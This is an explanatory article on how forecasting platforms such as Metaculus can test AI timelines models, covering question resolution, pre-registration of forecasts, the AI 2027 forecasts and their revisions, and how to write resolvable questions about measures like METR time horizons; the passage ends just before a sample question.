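# Using forecasting platforms to test AI timelines models

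## Forecasting platforms and timelines models

A forecasting platform is a website where many people estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A timelines model is a set of equations and estimates that predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do most human jobs. The model's main prediction is often for ten or more years ahead, too far off to check soon. But the same equations also imply nearer and more measurable predictions, such as how much computation the largest AI systems will use next year. A platform can host dated questions about these, and the answers provide evidence for or against the model.

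Metaculus, a forecasting platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, has hosted questions about AI since at least 2018. It recommends human forecasting mainly for problems with many variables, or with too little data for an explicit model. AI progress fits that description, but several researchers have built explicit models of it, so people can use both human judgement and equations to answer the same question.

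### From a draft question to a resolution

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Under the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, volunteer moderators review each draft, typically within a week or two, and either publish it or send it back with comments. They focus mostly on the resolution criteria, the written rules and sources that decide the answer. A writer should name a source that will still exist when the question ends, and add a fallback in case it doesn't. The writer also proposes a close date, after which nobody can enter or change a forecast, and a resolution date, an estimate of when the answer will be clear. Forecasting begins on the open date, when the question goes live. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages changing the wording, because a change could alter the meaning of forecasts already made.

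In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), the Metaculus user qumeric asked when an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. The question opened on 13 September 2022, with a close date of 31 December 2079. *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, adopts the same rules and repeats some of them. The AI must be tested on the most recent contest, and the problems must not be in its training data.

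Forty-one people forecast when the medal would come, each giving a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus combined the distributions. At one point before the answer was known, the combined forecast had a median of 7 January 2026. It gave a 25% probability to dates before 17 March 2025, 25% to dates after 16 June 2027, and 0.2% to dates after the end of 2079. By the end, the median had moved earlier, to 28 November 2025. The answer was 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the final median and also before the earlier forecast's 25th percentile.

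A question's resolution is the official record of its answer, and only Metaculus administrators can enter it. The resolution of the gold medal question gives the time as noon Coordinated Universal Time, Metaculus' default when the criteria settle the day but not the hour. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if reports conflict or the expected data never appear. They annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or if an assumption behind the question no longer holds. A conditional question counts only if a stated condition comes true, and administrators annul it if the condition fails. Nobody receives a score for an ambiguous or annulled question.

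### Question types and the community prediction

The gold-medal question is a date question, where forecasters spread their probability over possible days. A binary question resolves Yes or No, and Metaculus accepts any probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. For instance, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on 27 February 2025 and resolved Yes on 8 August. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, about a set of very hard mathematics problems, drew 293 forecasters. They gave this a 14% chance at one point, and the question resolved No.

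The answer to a numeric question is a quantity. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked what the top score would be on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August 2025. In the contest, AI programs solve abstract visual puzzles. The 124 forecasters' median was 23.95, with half of their probability between 21.96 and 26.68. The range on the page ended at 30, but the question's writer had left the upper bound open, so forecasters could put 8.7% of their probability on scores above 30. A closed bound would have prevented this, so Metaculus reserves closed bounds for limits that the answer cannot pass, such as 100% of a vote.

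Metaculus combines its users' current forecasts into a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%. With equal weights, the median is 60% and the average is 53%. Changing the 20% forecast to 1% would lower the average but leave the median at 60%, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the community prediction. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. By default, the community prediction excludes forecasts by bots.

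Platforms often group related questions by theme. A tournament divides prize money among the best forecasters, while a question series has a leaderboard but no prize pool. Metaculus lists dozens of series, including one with 16 questions about the scenario *AI 2027*.

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. A price of 30 cents for a share that pays one dollar implies a probability of roughly 30%. Metaculus users instead enter probabilities directly, and the scoring rule gives them the best expected result when they enter what they really believe. On date and numeric questions, this produces a full probability curve, which researchers can compare with a model's curve for the same quantity. A prediction market can also use a Metaculus question to decide its outcome. For example, the Manifold market on the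 programming olympiad pays out on Yes if the Metaculus question resolves to a date before 2026, which it did.

### What a timelines model contains

A small invented model has all the parts of a real one. Suppose a researcher thinks that human-level AI will arrive when somebody trains a system with 10^31 arithmetic operations. Suppose also that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 10^26 operations, and that the record grows by a factor of 3.16 a year, or tenfold every two years. These three numbers are the model's inputs, the quantities it takes as given. A single equation turns them into a date:

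arrival = 2025 + log(operations needed ÷ operations in 2025) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The logarithms count factors of ten. The system needs five more of them, and training runs grow by half of one each year, so the wait is ten years. The model's headline prediction, its main long-range output, is the start of 2035. The equation also gives the size of the largest training run in each earlier year, such as 10^27 operations at the start of 2027 and 10^28 at the start of 2029. These nearer, measurable outputs are the model's intermediate predictions.

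Other growth rates change both kinds of output:

| Yearly growth factor | Largest training run, start of 2027 | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 operations | mid-2041 |
| 3.16 | 10^27 operations | start of 2035 |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^27 operations | early 2032 |

A measurement at the start of 2027 could distinguish these growth rates, because each row predicts a run two and a half times as large as the row above. It would not test the other uncertain input, the number of operations that human-level AI needs. A researcher who believes that number is 10^35, and who accepts growth by a factor of 3.16 a year, would make the same prediction for 2027 as others who accept that growth rate, but would predict human-level AI in 2043.

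Real models have more inputs, and each input usually has a probability distribution over its possible values. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Many models also replace raw computation with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "compute-centric" for models that extrapolate from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation.

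Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report for the funder Open Philanthropy uses comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with quantitative forecasts, describes a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model simulates how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

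### Three ways to set a model beside a platform

Nobody in 2026 can check a headline prediction for 2035. Other fields have the same problem. At a 2019 workshop that Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarise in *Measurement in AI Policy*, the economist Susan Athey gave the example of an education programme meant to raise earnings later in life. Researchers cannot wait ten years to evaluate it, so they look for a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result. Athey warned that improving the short-term measure can sometimes conflict with the long-term goal. A timelines model's intermediate predictions are the natural short-term measures, and a platform can turn each into a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer.

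In early 2027, researchers can then test the model without relying on anyone's opinion of it by looking up the largest known training run. If that run used about 10^27 operations, the invented model has passed a small test. If it used 4 × 10^26, the growth estimate was too high, and with the observed growth rate, the model forecasts human-level AI in 2041.

A researcher can compare the model with a crowd's forecast much earlier, because the forecast is available before the outcome is known. During 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The invented model's date of 2035 is about four years later than that median but still within the middle half of the crowd's distribution. The gap may mean that the model is wrong, that the crowd is wrong, or that "general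 AI" on Metaculus and "human-level AI" in the model are different things. Agreement would also be weak evidence, since many forecasters may have read the model and moved toward it. Metaculus itself says that individual errors balance out only if the whole group does not lean the same way. Still, a large gap helps a researcher see which of the model's claims are unusual and therefore worth writing a precise question about.

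A crowd's estimates can also be used as inputs to the model. The researcher behind the invented model might distrust the growth factor of 3.16 and look for a better one on Metaculus, where one series on AI training and compute has 22 questions. If the community prediction there implied a factor of 5, the headline prediction would move from 2035 to 2032. The revised model may well be better, since the crowd may know about investment plans that the researcher overlooked. But replacing an input revises the model without testing it, because the replacement could not have shown the model to be false. It also makes later comparisons with the crowd harder to interpret, because any agreement then comes partly from the crowd's own estimate.

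Only a comparison with outcomes tests a timelines model. A forecasting platform can support that comparison even if nobody enters a forecast, because it needs to supply only the question, the resolution criteria and the resolution. Crowd forecasts provide a second set of predictions to compare with the model's, and they can be checked against the same outcomes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has checked people's forecasts for 2025 against that year's AI progress. Such a check evaluates the forecasters, and it bears on a timelines model only if the model predicted the same quantities.

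### The tournament of 2018–2019 and the research agenda of 2020

An early forecasting tournament on AI progress tested people rather than models. Metaculus ran it between December 2018 and December 2019 with the AI Index, a Stanford University project that collects data on AI. Mishra and colleagues report that the organisers used structured interviews to find 100 questions that policymakers would value, on subjects such as benchmark results and landmark events, and that the community made 2,700 predictions. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, the community averaged 0.146, clearly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. However, many of the questions had not yet resolved, and those that resolve early may not be typical of the rest. The score also did not measure how well the same people, or any model, would forecast ten years ahead.

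Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) took up that problem in a research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of each other's answers between rounds. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part, and 12 of those later rated a list of research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The experts gave the highest mean importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, whether with historical data or with near-term progress, although only eight of them rated it. They gave it 3.84 for feasibility, against an average of 3.35. They rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be at 4.1 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility rating on the list.

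The agenda left open whether near-term progress can validate a longer-range forecast before it resolves, but it proposed a small experiment suited to this question. A researcher would use the size of the largest trained model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset to predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, on a fixed date such as 1 January 2021. Anyone could check both the inputs and the predicted score within months.

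Six years later, there were still few records of the kind such checks would produce. In a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mainly by language models under their direction, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies compare influential models' predictions with outcomes as the evidence accumulates.

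## Fixing a model's claim in advance

A timelines model can give several dates for the same event, depending on its version, its settings, and whether someone reports the median or the most likely year. A person who chooses among these dates after learning the outcome can make the model look right or wrong. Researchers can prevent this by choosing and publishing a claim before the outcome is known.

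### Inputs, intermediate predictions and headline predictions

A claim can concern an input, an intermediate prediction or the headline prediction, and the implications of an error differ for each. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), contains all three. It estimates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% success. Eli Lifland's central estimates were that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months and that a superhuman coder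 needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, takes about 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years in 2031. Lifland thought it equally likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which brings the date forward to 2028. Both dates leave out the model's other adjustments, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. The doubling time is an input, and the date of the superhuman coder is the main prediction. An intermediate prediction is the horizon in September 2026, which would be 4 hours with steady doublings or about 7 hours with accelerating ones.

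If METR found that the horizon was really doubling every 9 months, a modeller could correct that input and rerun the model, which would move the steady-doubling date from 2031 to 2037. The equations might still be sound. A miss on an intermediate prediction is harder to interpret, because several inputs and equations produce it. A horizon of 7 hours in September 2026 could mean that doublings are accelerating, or that they are steady but take only 3.7 months, and the second explanation puts the headline date in 2030 instead of 2028. A miss on the headline prediction counts against the whole model, but it comes late and doesn't show where the error is. A correct prediction can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions may cancel.

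Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, reviews the Biological Anchors report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the report was right that AI would improve with effective compute, and close on several inputs, but that a bad estimate of how fast algorithms improve put its headline date about twenty years too late. That judgement is partly a forecast, since the date hasn't come. Success on intermediate predictions can be just as hard to interpret, since people can agree on them and still expect different headline dates, as in the previous section's example. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that a person may expect human-level AI late only because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of it.

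### What to freeze

Pre-registration means publishing a forecast, the model version behind it and the rule for judging it before anyone knows the answer. For a timelines model, a complete pre-registration also includes the parameter settings, the full probability distribution and the assumed conditions. If any of this is missing, people can reinterpret the forecast later.

The archived version of a model has to include its code, because the code can differ from the description. In December 2025, a correction to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast disclosed a bug in how the program calculated the speed of AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the correction's example, research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. The intended formula gives 1.87 halfway through, but the program would have given 3.06. The bug changed the model's median by about nine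 months. Without an archived copy of the program, a defender of the model could say that the "real" forecast was whichever did better, the one from the program or the one from the described formula.

A model's settings can change its forecast more than a bug does. The other method in the same forecast estimates the gaps between a benchmark and real work. Using it, Lifland got a median of 2028, Nikola Jurkovic got 2027, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032. A registration that gave only the model's name would be consistent with all three dates.

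A median alone also leaves too many outcomes open. Lifland's 80% interval with this method ran from 2025 to after 2050, so almost any outcome would fall inside it. The full distribution gives a probability for each possible date, which can be scored. A predicted date with no stated probability is even harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a prediction by the AI company Anthropic about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others are less clear. If the date passes without AGI, a 90% forecast would score badly and a 20% forecast fairly well.

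A forecast applies only under the conditions it assumes. A forecaster who hasn't listed them can blame a miss on a war, a new law or a chip shortage, and say the model never covered such things.

The judging rule should state what counts as success, who decides, from which source and on what date. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. This definition is precise, but outsiders can't see inside the company, and Redwood Research warns that a verdict from public evidence could come late if companies don't release their most powerful systems.

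Changes to the rule also make results hard to compare over time. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project regraded the predictions in *AI 2027*. It dropped some older predictions and changed how it estimated the effect of AI on research. It also wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure of how much the public cares about AI, where the scenario had missed by the most. The group disclosed all this, and the new methods may be better. But it questioned that measure after seeing a bad result, and a fixed rule is meant to keep such doubts from changing the grade.

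A full registration can be short. For the invented model of the previous section, it might state that version 1, frozen on 1 January 2025, starts from a run of 10^26 operations. Yearly growth would follow a lognormal distribution, with an 80% probability of falling between a factor of 2 and a factor of 5. For the largest known training run at the start of 2027, this gives a median of 10^27 operations and an 80% interval from 4 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27. The forecast assumes no other conditions, and Epoch AI's published estimate on 1 March 2027 determines the outcome. If that estimate were 2 × 10^26, the model would have given a result that low only about a 1% chance, and its author could not call the result consistent with the forecast.

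### Pre-registration in experimental science

Psychologists and medical researchers have longer experience with the practice. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: specifying the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan where others can find it before observing the results, and reporting every planned analysis. Full reporting matters for forecasts too, because a modeller who registers twenty predictions and later mentions only the eight that came true hides most of the evidence.

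One purpose of fixing a claim in advance is to prevent "hypothesizing after results are known", or HARKing, where a researcher fits a theory to a finding and then presents the theory as if it came first. According to *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, hindsight bias can cause this without any intent to deceive. Vague registrations help little, though. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that a more specific claim, such as a range for the size of an effect, makes a more severe test. For example, a stated range for the growth of training runs could prove wrong far more easily than the claim that they will keep growing.

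Some journals go further with registered reports, in which reviewers examine the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* explains that this can help test theories because supporters and opponents can agree beforehand on reasonable assumptions and methods, which leaves both sides less freedom to dismiss the result. A bet between a modeller and a critic can serve the same purpose. The AI Futures Project offers in its *About Us* to look for a bet with anyone who disagrees with one of its forecasts.

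Preregistration has had mixed results in science. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, either followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues on theoretical grounds that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration.

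Forecasting has some advantages over preregistering an experiment. An experimenter might look at the data before registering a plan, but nobody in 2025 could look up the largest training run of 2027. On a platform, an administrator records the answer, so the forecaster cannot quietly depart from the analysis plan. However, a psychologist can often repeat an experiment with new participants, whereas a forecast for 2027 can be checked against only one result.

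### A most likely year, a median and a scenario

A distribution has several reasonable "central" values, and for AI timelines they can be years apart. Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps method adds up the time needed for several remaining steps, and most of the steps have lognormal distributions, which cannot go below zero but have a long tail of high values. For making the system fast and cheap enough, Lifland's 80% interval runs from 1 to 48 months. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

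median = √(1 × 48) ≈ 6.9 months

The mode, or most likely value, is much lower than the median. It equals the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ measures the spread of the logarithm and is about 1.5 here. The mode is therefore 0.7 months, while the mean is about 22 months, because the long tail raises the median and the mean but has little effect on the mode.

Whole models behave in the same way. These are Lifland's results for the superhuman coder, before and after he revised the models in May 2025:

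| Method and version | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmark gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmark gaps, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

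From the last row, a person could truthfully report either that the model's most likely years included 2027 or that it gave less than a 50% chance to any date before March 2030.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that tells a single story in far more detail than any probability distribution. Its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 when the project began and 2028 when the story was published. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing them would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" case, so even at publication he thought events would probably move more slowly.

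The details of a scenario are less likely than its overall course. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the authors had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI systems develop. He also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%, so a story made only of likely months would be unusually calm.

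A tester can extract separate claims from *AI 2027* and ask its authors for a probability on each, since it makes little sense to score the whole scenario as one prediction. The AI Futures Project also indicates how far into the story such claims should go. It starts its role-playing exercises in the story's April 2027 because that is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

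### The January 2026 clarification

At the end of December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates than the models behind *AI 2027*, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The Irish Examiner, for instance, wrote at the start of *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

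They objected that some articles implied they had been confident of a breakthrough in 2027, although they had stressed their uncertainty in the scenario. Some articles also compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with the new model's output at median settings. Several attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the website used Lifland's settings by default.

A model's output at median settings can differ from its median output, though the two are easily confused. To produce the output at median settings, a program sets every input to its median and runs the model once. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so median settings give a total of 4 years. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations total 4 years or less, and the median total is 10 years. The gap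 is rarely this large in real models, but according to the clarification, the two figures sometimes differ significantly.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Kokotajlo's change was about two and a half years, but measuring from the scenario's 2027 instead of his earlier median adds another year. The authors conceded that they had not reported their old medians or new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

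The same post shows how much information is lost when forecasters don't record full distributions. For 2018, the authors could find only a Metaculus entry in which Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, so they guessed a median of "something like 2070". Where he had named only a year, they assumed the middle of that year.

### The assumption of no deliberate slowdown

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption, and no slowdown imposed by a government or by the companies themselves. The lack of a superhuman coder by 2030 would count against the forecast only if these assumptions held. If a government halted large training runs in 2027, for example, the forecast would remain untested.

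A forecast with this assumption usually gives earlier dates than one for the world as it is. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. The overall probability is then:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The 50% forecast answers an ordinary platform question and the 60% forecast answers a conditional one, so scoring the 60% forecast against the ordinary question will make the model look overconfident.

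The AI Futures Project had not clearly separated forecasts that allow for slowdowns from those that don't. In its 2026 update, it admitted that its supporting documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although the authors had thought little about the matter and some had assumed the opposite. It decided that its future forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", and it edited the documents to match. The new wording is clearer, but readers can't tell from it what each author meant by earlier forecasts.

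A condition that the prediction applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development may excuse too many wrong predictions, since some law, safety review or cautious decision will always have made progress slower than technically feasible. A usable registration needs a threshold for what counts as a slowdown, such as a legal limit or announced pause that cuts the leading company's training computation by half for at least six months, and somebody other than the modeller to decide whether it was met. Even then, the condition may distort the test, because governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly. The test counts only cases without a slowdown, so it would include too many in which progress was slow anyway. Intermediate predictions that fall due before a slowdown begins avoid this problem.

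### Revised models and frozen versions

The AI Futures Project said in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Anyone with an archived copy of an old version can still score it after a new one is published. If people judge only the newest version, a critic could fairly object that the model can never be wrong, because a new version replaces each one before its dates arrive.

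Lifland's April 2025 time-horizon model gave about a 50% chance that no company would have a superhuman coder by the end of August 2027. The May 2025 version, with a median of February 2029, gave that outcome a higher probability, so it will score better if the outcome occurs. This one result wouldn't refute either version, but each would have a score that later revisions can't change.

For a fair record, each version of a model should be scored only on questions that were still open when its author froze it. The record should include every version, since one of a dozen variants will probably do well by luck. Versions should also be compared at the same length of time before the outcome. Suppose the invented model's January 2025 version gives a 50% chance that the largest training run will reach 10^27 operations by the start of 2027, and its July 2026 version gives 20%. If no run gets that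 far, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.04. The later version scores much better, but its author had eighteen more months of data. Comparing each version with a simple extrapolation made on the same day would show whether the model improved on that extrapolation.

A long run of revisions in one direction also suggests a persistent error, because a forecaster who can foresee the direction of the next revision should already have made it. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026, when it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

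The objection still partly holds, because the newest version of a model is the one people use, and it always has the shortest record. Older versions' scores support it only to the extent that it shares their equations and inputs. Those scores may also reflect the author's judgement, if the author adjusted the model's output before publishing it. In April 2025, the median date for the superhuman coder in Lifland's model was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030 because he suspected that the model had unknown faults. He wrote in 2026 that 2030 now looked closer to right. If he is correct, his distrust of the model improved the forecast, and anyone who saw only the published forecast would wrongly credit the model.

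## Writing a question that can be resolved

A forecast of the largest training run can be resolved with one number from one published source. Most claims about what AI can do are harder to settle. One example is the claim that a superhuman coder, the AI system whose arrival Lifland and Jurkovic tried to forecast, will exist in 2027. Outsiders might learn of such a system from a test result, a statement by the company that built it, or experts who weigh the evidence. The question writer has to choose which of these will resolve the question, and the choice can change the answer.

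### What to measure

The word "exist" is already unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example about a driverless taxi company: "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could all count as expanding, and they could come months apart. A superhuman coder could count as existing when a company finishes training it, when its engineers start using it, or when customers can buy it. If training ends in November 2027 and sales begin in March 2028, whether the claim is true depends on which of these meanings is used.

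Numerical quantities can be just as unclear. Operations per dollar, for example, is a common input to timelines models. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) points out that its value depends on whether the operations use 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on whether a multiplication combined with an addition counts as one operation or two. That last choice alone changes the result by a factor of two, nearly as much as the gap between neighbouring growth rates in the invented model's table. The dollars are unclear too, since some AI companies raise money from chip suppliers and then spend it on those suppliers' chips.

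A short definition can remove some of this trouble. Sempere also contributed to *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech, Yagudin and colleagues, 2023), a long list of AI questions that Arb Research prepared with funding from Open Philanthropy. It counts any addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers as one operation, however large the numbers are. It defines a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, has done a training run at least a hundredth as large as the biggest at the time. A list of named companies would be simpler but could miss a newcomer. However, the definition depends on somebody keeping a good record of the largest training runs.

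A question about a rate of change must state the period it covers. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer historical trend. If a question refers only to "the doubling time", any of the three could count as the answer. It is safer to ask for the time horizon itself on a stated date.

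The test set-up can matter more than the period. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar interactive environments and works out their goals. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which lets the model carry notes forward. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question about whether the model would reach 80% would have resolved "no" with the standard harness and "yes" with the adapter. Forecasters sometimes notice when a question leaves out the set-up. On a Manifold market about whether an AI will be able to play computer games in 2028, one trader asked whether it must play in real time or could take unlimited time between moves.

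For the superhuman coder, METR's 80% time horizon is a convenient quantity. Suppose that it starts at the 15 minutes measured in March 2025. By the end of 2027, 33 months later, it would reach:

| Doubling time | Doublings | 80% time horizon, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 6 | 16 hours |
| 4.5 months | 7.3 | 40 hours |
| 4 months | 8.3 | 76 hours |

A threshold of 40 hours, a normal working week, would therefore separate fast growth from slow growth.

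### The source and the dates

A good question specifies exactly where the answer will appear. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) is about the winner of that year's ARC Prize contest. The question's writer linked to the organisers' leaderboard and named the column to read, because the leaderboard covered more than one version of the benchmark. Forecasting would stop on 3 November 2025. The platform would determine the answer once the organisers had announced the winners, so a high score partway through the contest would not settle the question.

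A question's opening and closing dates determine how long its writer must rely on the resolution source. RyanBeck (2024) asked, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests. The question opened on 1 January 2024, closed on 31 December, and resolved No five days later. Its 489 forecasters had put the chance of a win at about 1%. The short window made the question easy to resolve, but the result gave little information about how close AI had come to winning.

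A question that asks for a date can stay open for decades. The one on general AI discussed below opened in 2020 and closes in 2200. The long window covers late arrival dates, but over 180 years the named tests may fall out of use and the people who wrote the rules will die. A writer can avoid much of this by asking a series of yearly questions, each with a current source. But the writer then has to keep rewriting the questions, and a change in wording between years can be mistaken for a change in AI.

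Test results also appear later than the systems they describe. If a company releases a system in December 2027 and METR measures it in February 2028, a question with a single deadline of 31 December 2027 would resolve No. The METR question therefore needs a deadline for releasing the system and a later one for publishing the measurement.

### Ranges and bounds

A percentage must fall between 0 and 100, so the range of a numeric question about one is easy to set. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* was about the share of simple programming problems that an AI solves with its first answer. For one year, forecasters had a median of 42.5% and put half their probability between 32.9% and 54.6%. The answer was 54.5%. For another year, their median was 11.9% and the answer was 7.08%. Only a handful of people made forecasts.

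A time horizon has no natural maximum, and experts can badly underestimate it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that her mid-January forecast of the year's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too low by early March. An upper bound set slightly above an expert's guess can therefore become obsolete within weeks. If a question about the end of 2027 had capped answers at 50 hours, a forecaster who expected doublings every four months could not have entered their prediction of 76 hours.

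An open lower bound matters on date questions because judges may later decide that an early system had qualified. Metaculus' question on weakly general AI has one, and forecasters put 0.1% of their probability on dates before March 2020.

A numeric question gives more information than a binary one, but it needs an exact answer. If an AI completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the testers may be able to say only that its time horizon exceeds some value, such as 60 hours. That result would not resolve a numeric question, but it would resolve a binary question with a lower threshold, such as whether the horizon had reached 40 hours.

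### When the source changes or disappears

METR replaced its original time-horizon measurements with version 1.1 in January 2026. The AI Futures Project switched to the new version for its first-quarter update and noted that the trend was faster than in version 1.0. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. They attributed the changes partly to the revised measurements, and also to further analysis of the existing data and results from newly tested systems, which continued the fast trend.

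This creates a problem for any question that was already open. Suppose a system had a horizon of 38 hours under the old version and 42 hours under the new one. A question with a 40-hour threshold would resolve No or Yes depending on which version its administrator used. Requiring the old version is risky because METR may stop applying it to new systems. If the writer instead accepts whichever version is newest at resolution, forecasters must predict METR's methods as well as AI progress. A reasonable compromise is to use the version that was current when the question opened until METR stops reporting it, and then switch to its successor. Where METR has measured the same systems with both versions, a modeller can see how much of any difference in horizon comes from the method.

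A benchmark can also lose its value without any change in scoring, because it no longer shows further progress once the best systems score close to 100%. Mathers and colleagues warn that test questions, or close variants of them, may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. To reduce this risk, a question writer can require new problems, as in the programming olympiad question, which specified the most recent contest.

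Sources may also disappear. Several questions on Arb Research's list rely on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and one of them is how many of the site's benchmarks will have more than ten entries in 2040. That question has no sensible answer if the site is gone. For most of the others, a second leaderboard or a fresh run of the benchmark could be a fallback.

With these choices made, a first version of the superhuman-coder question might read:

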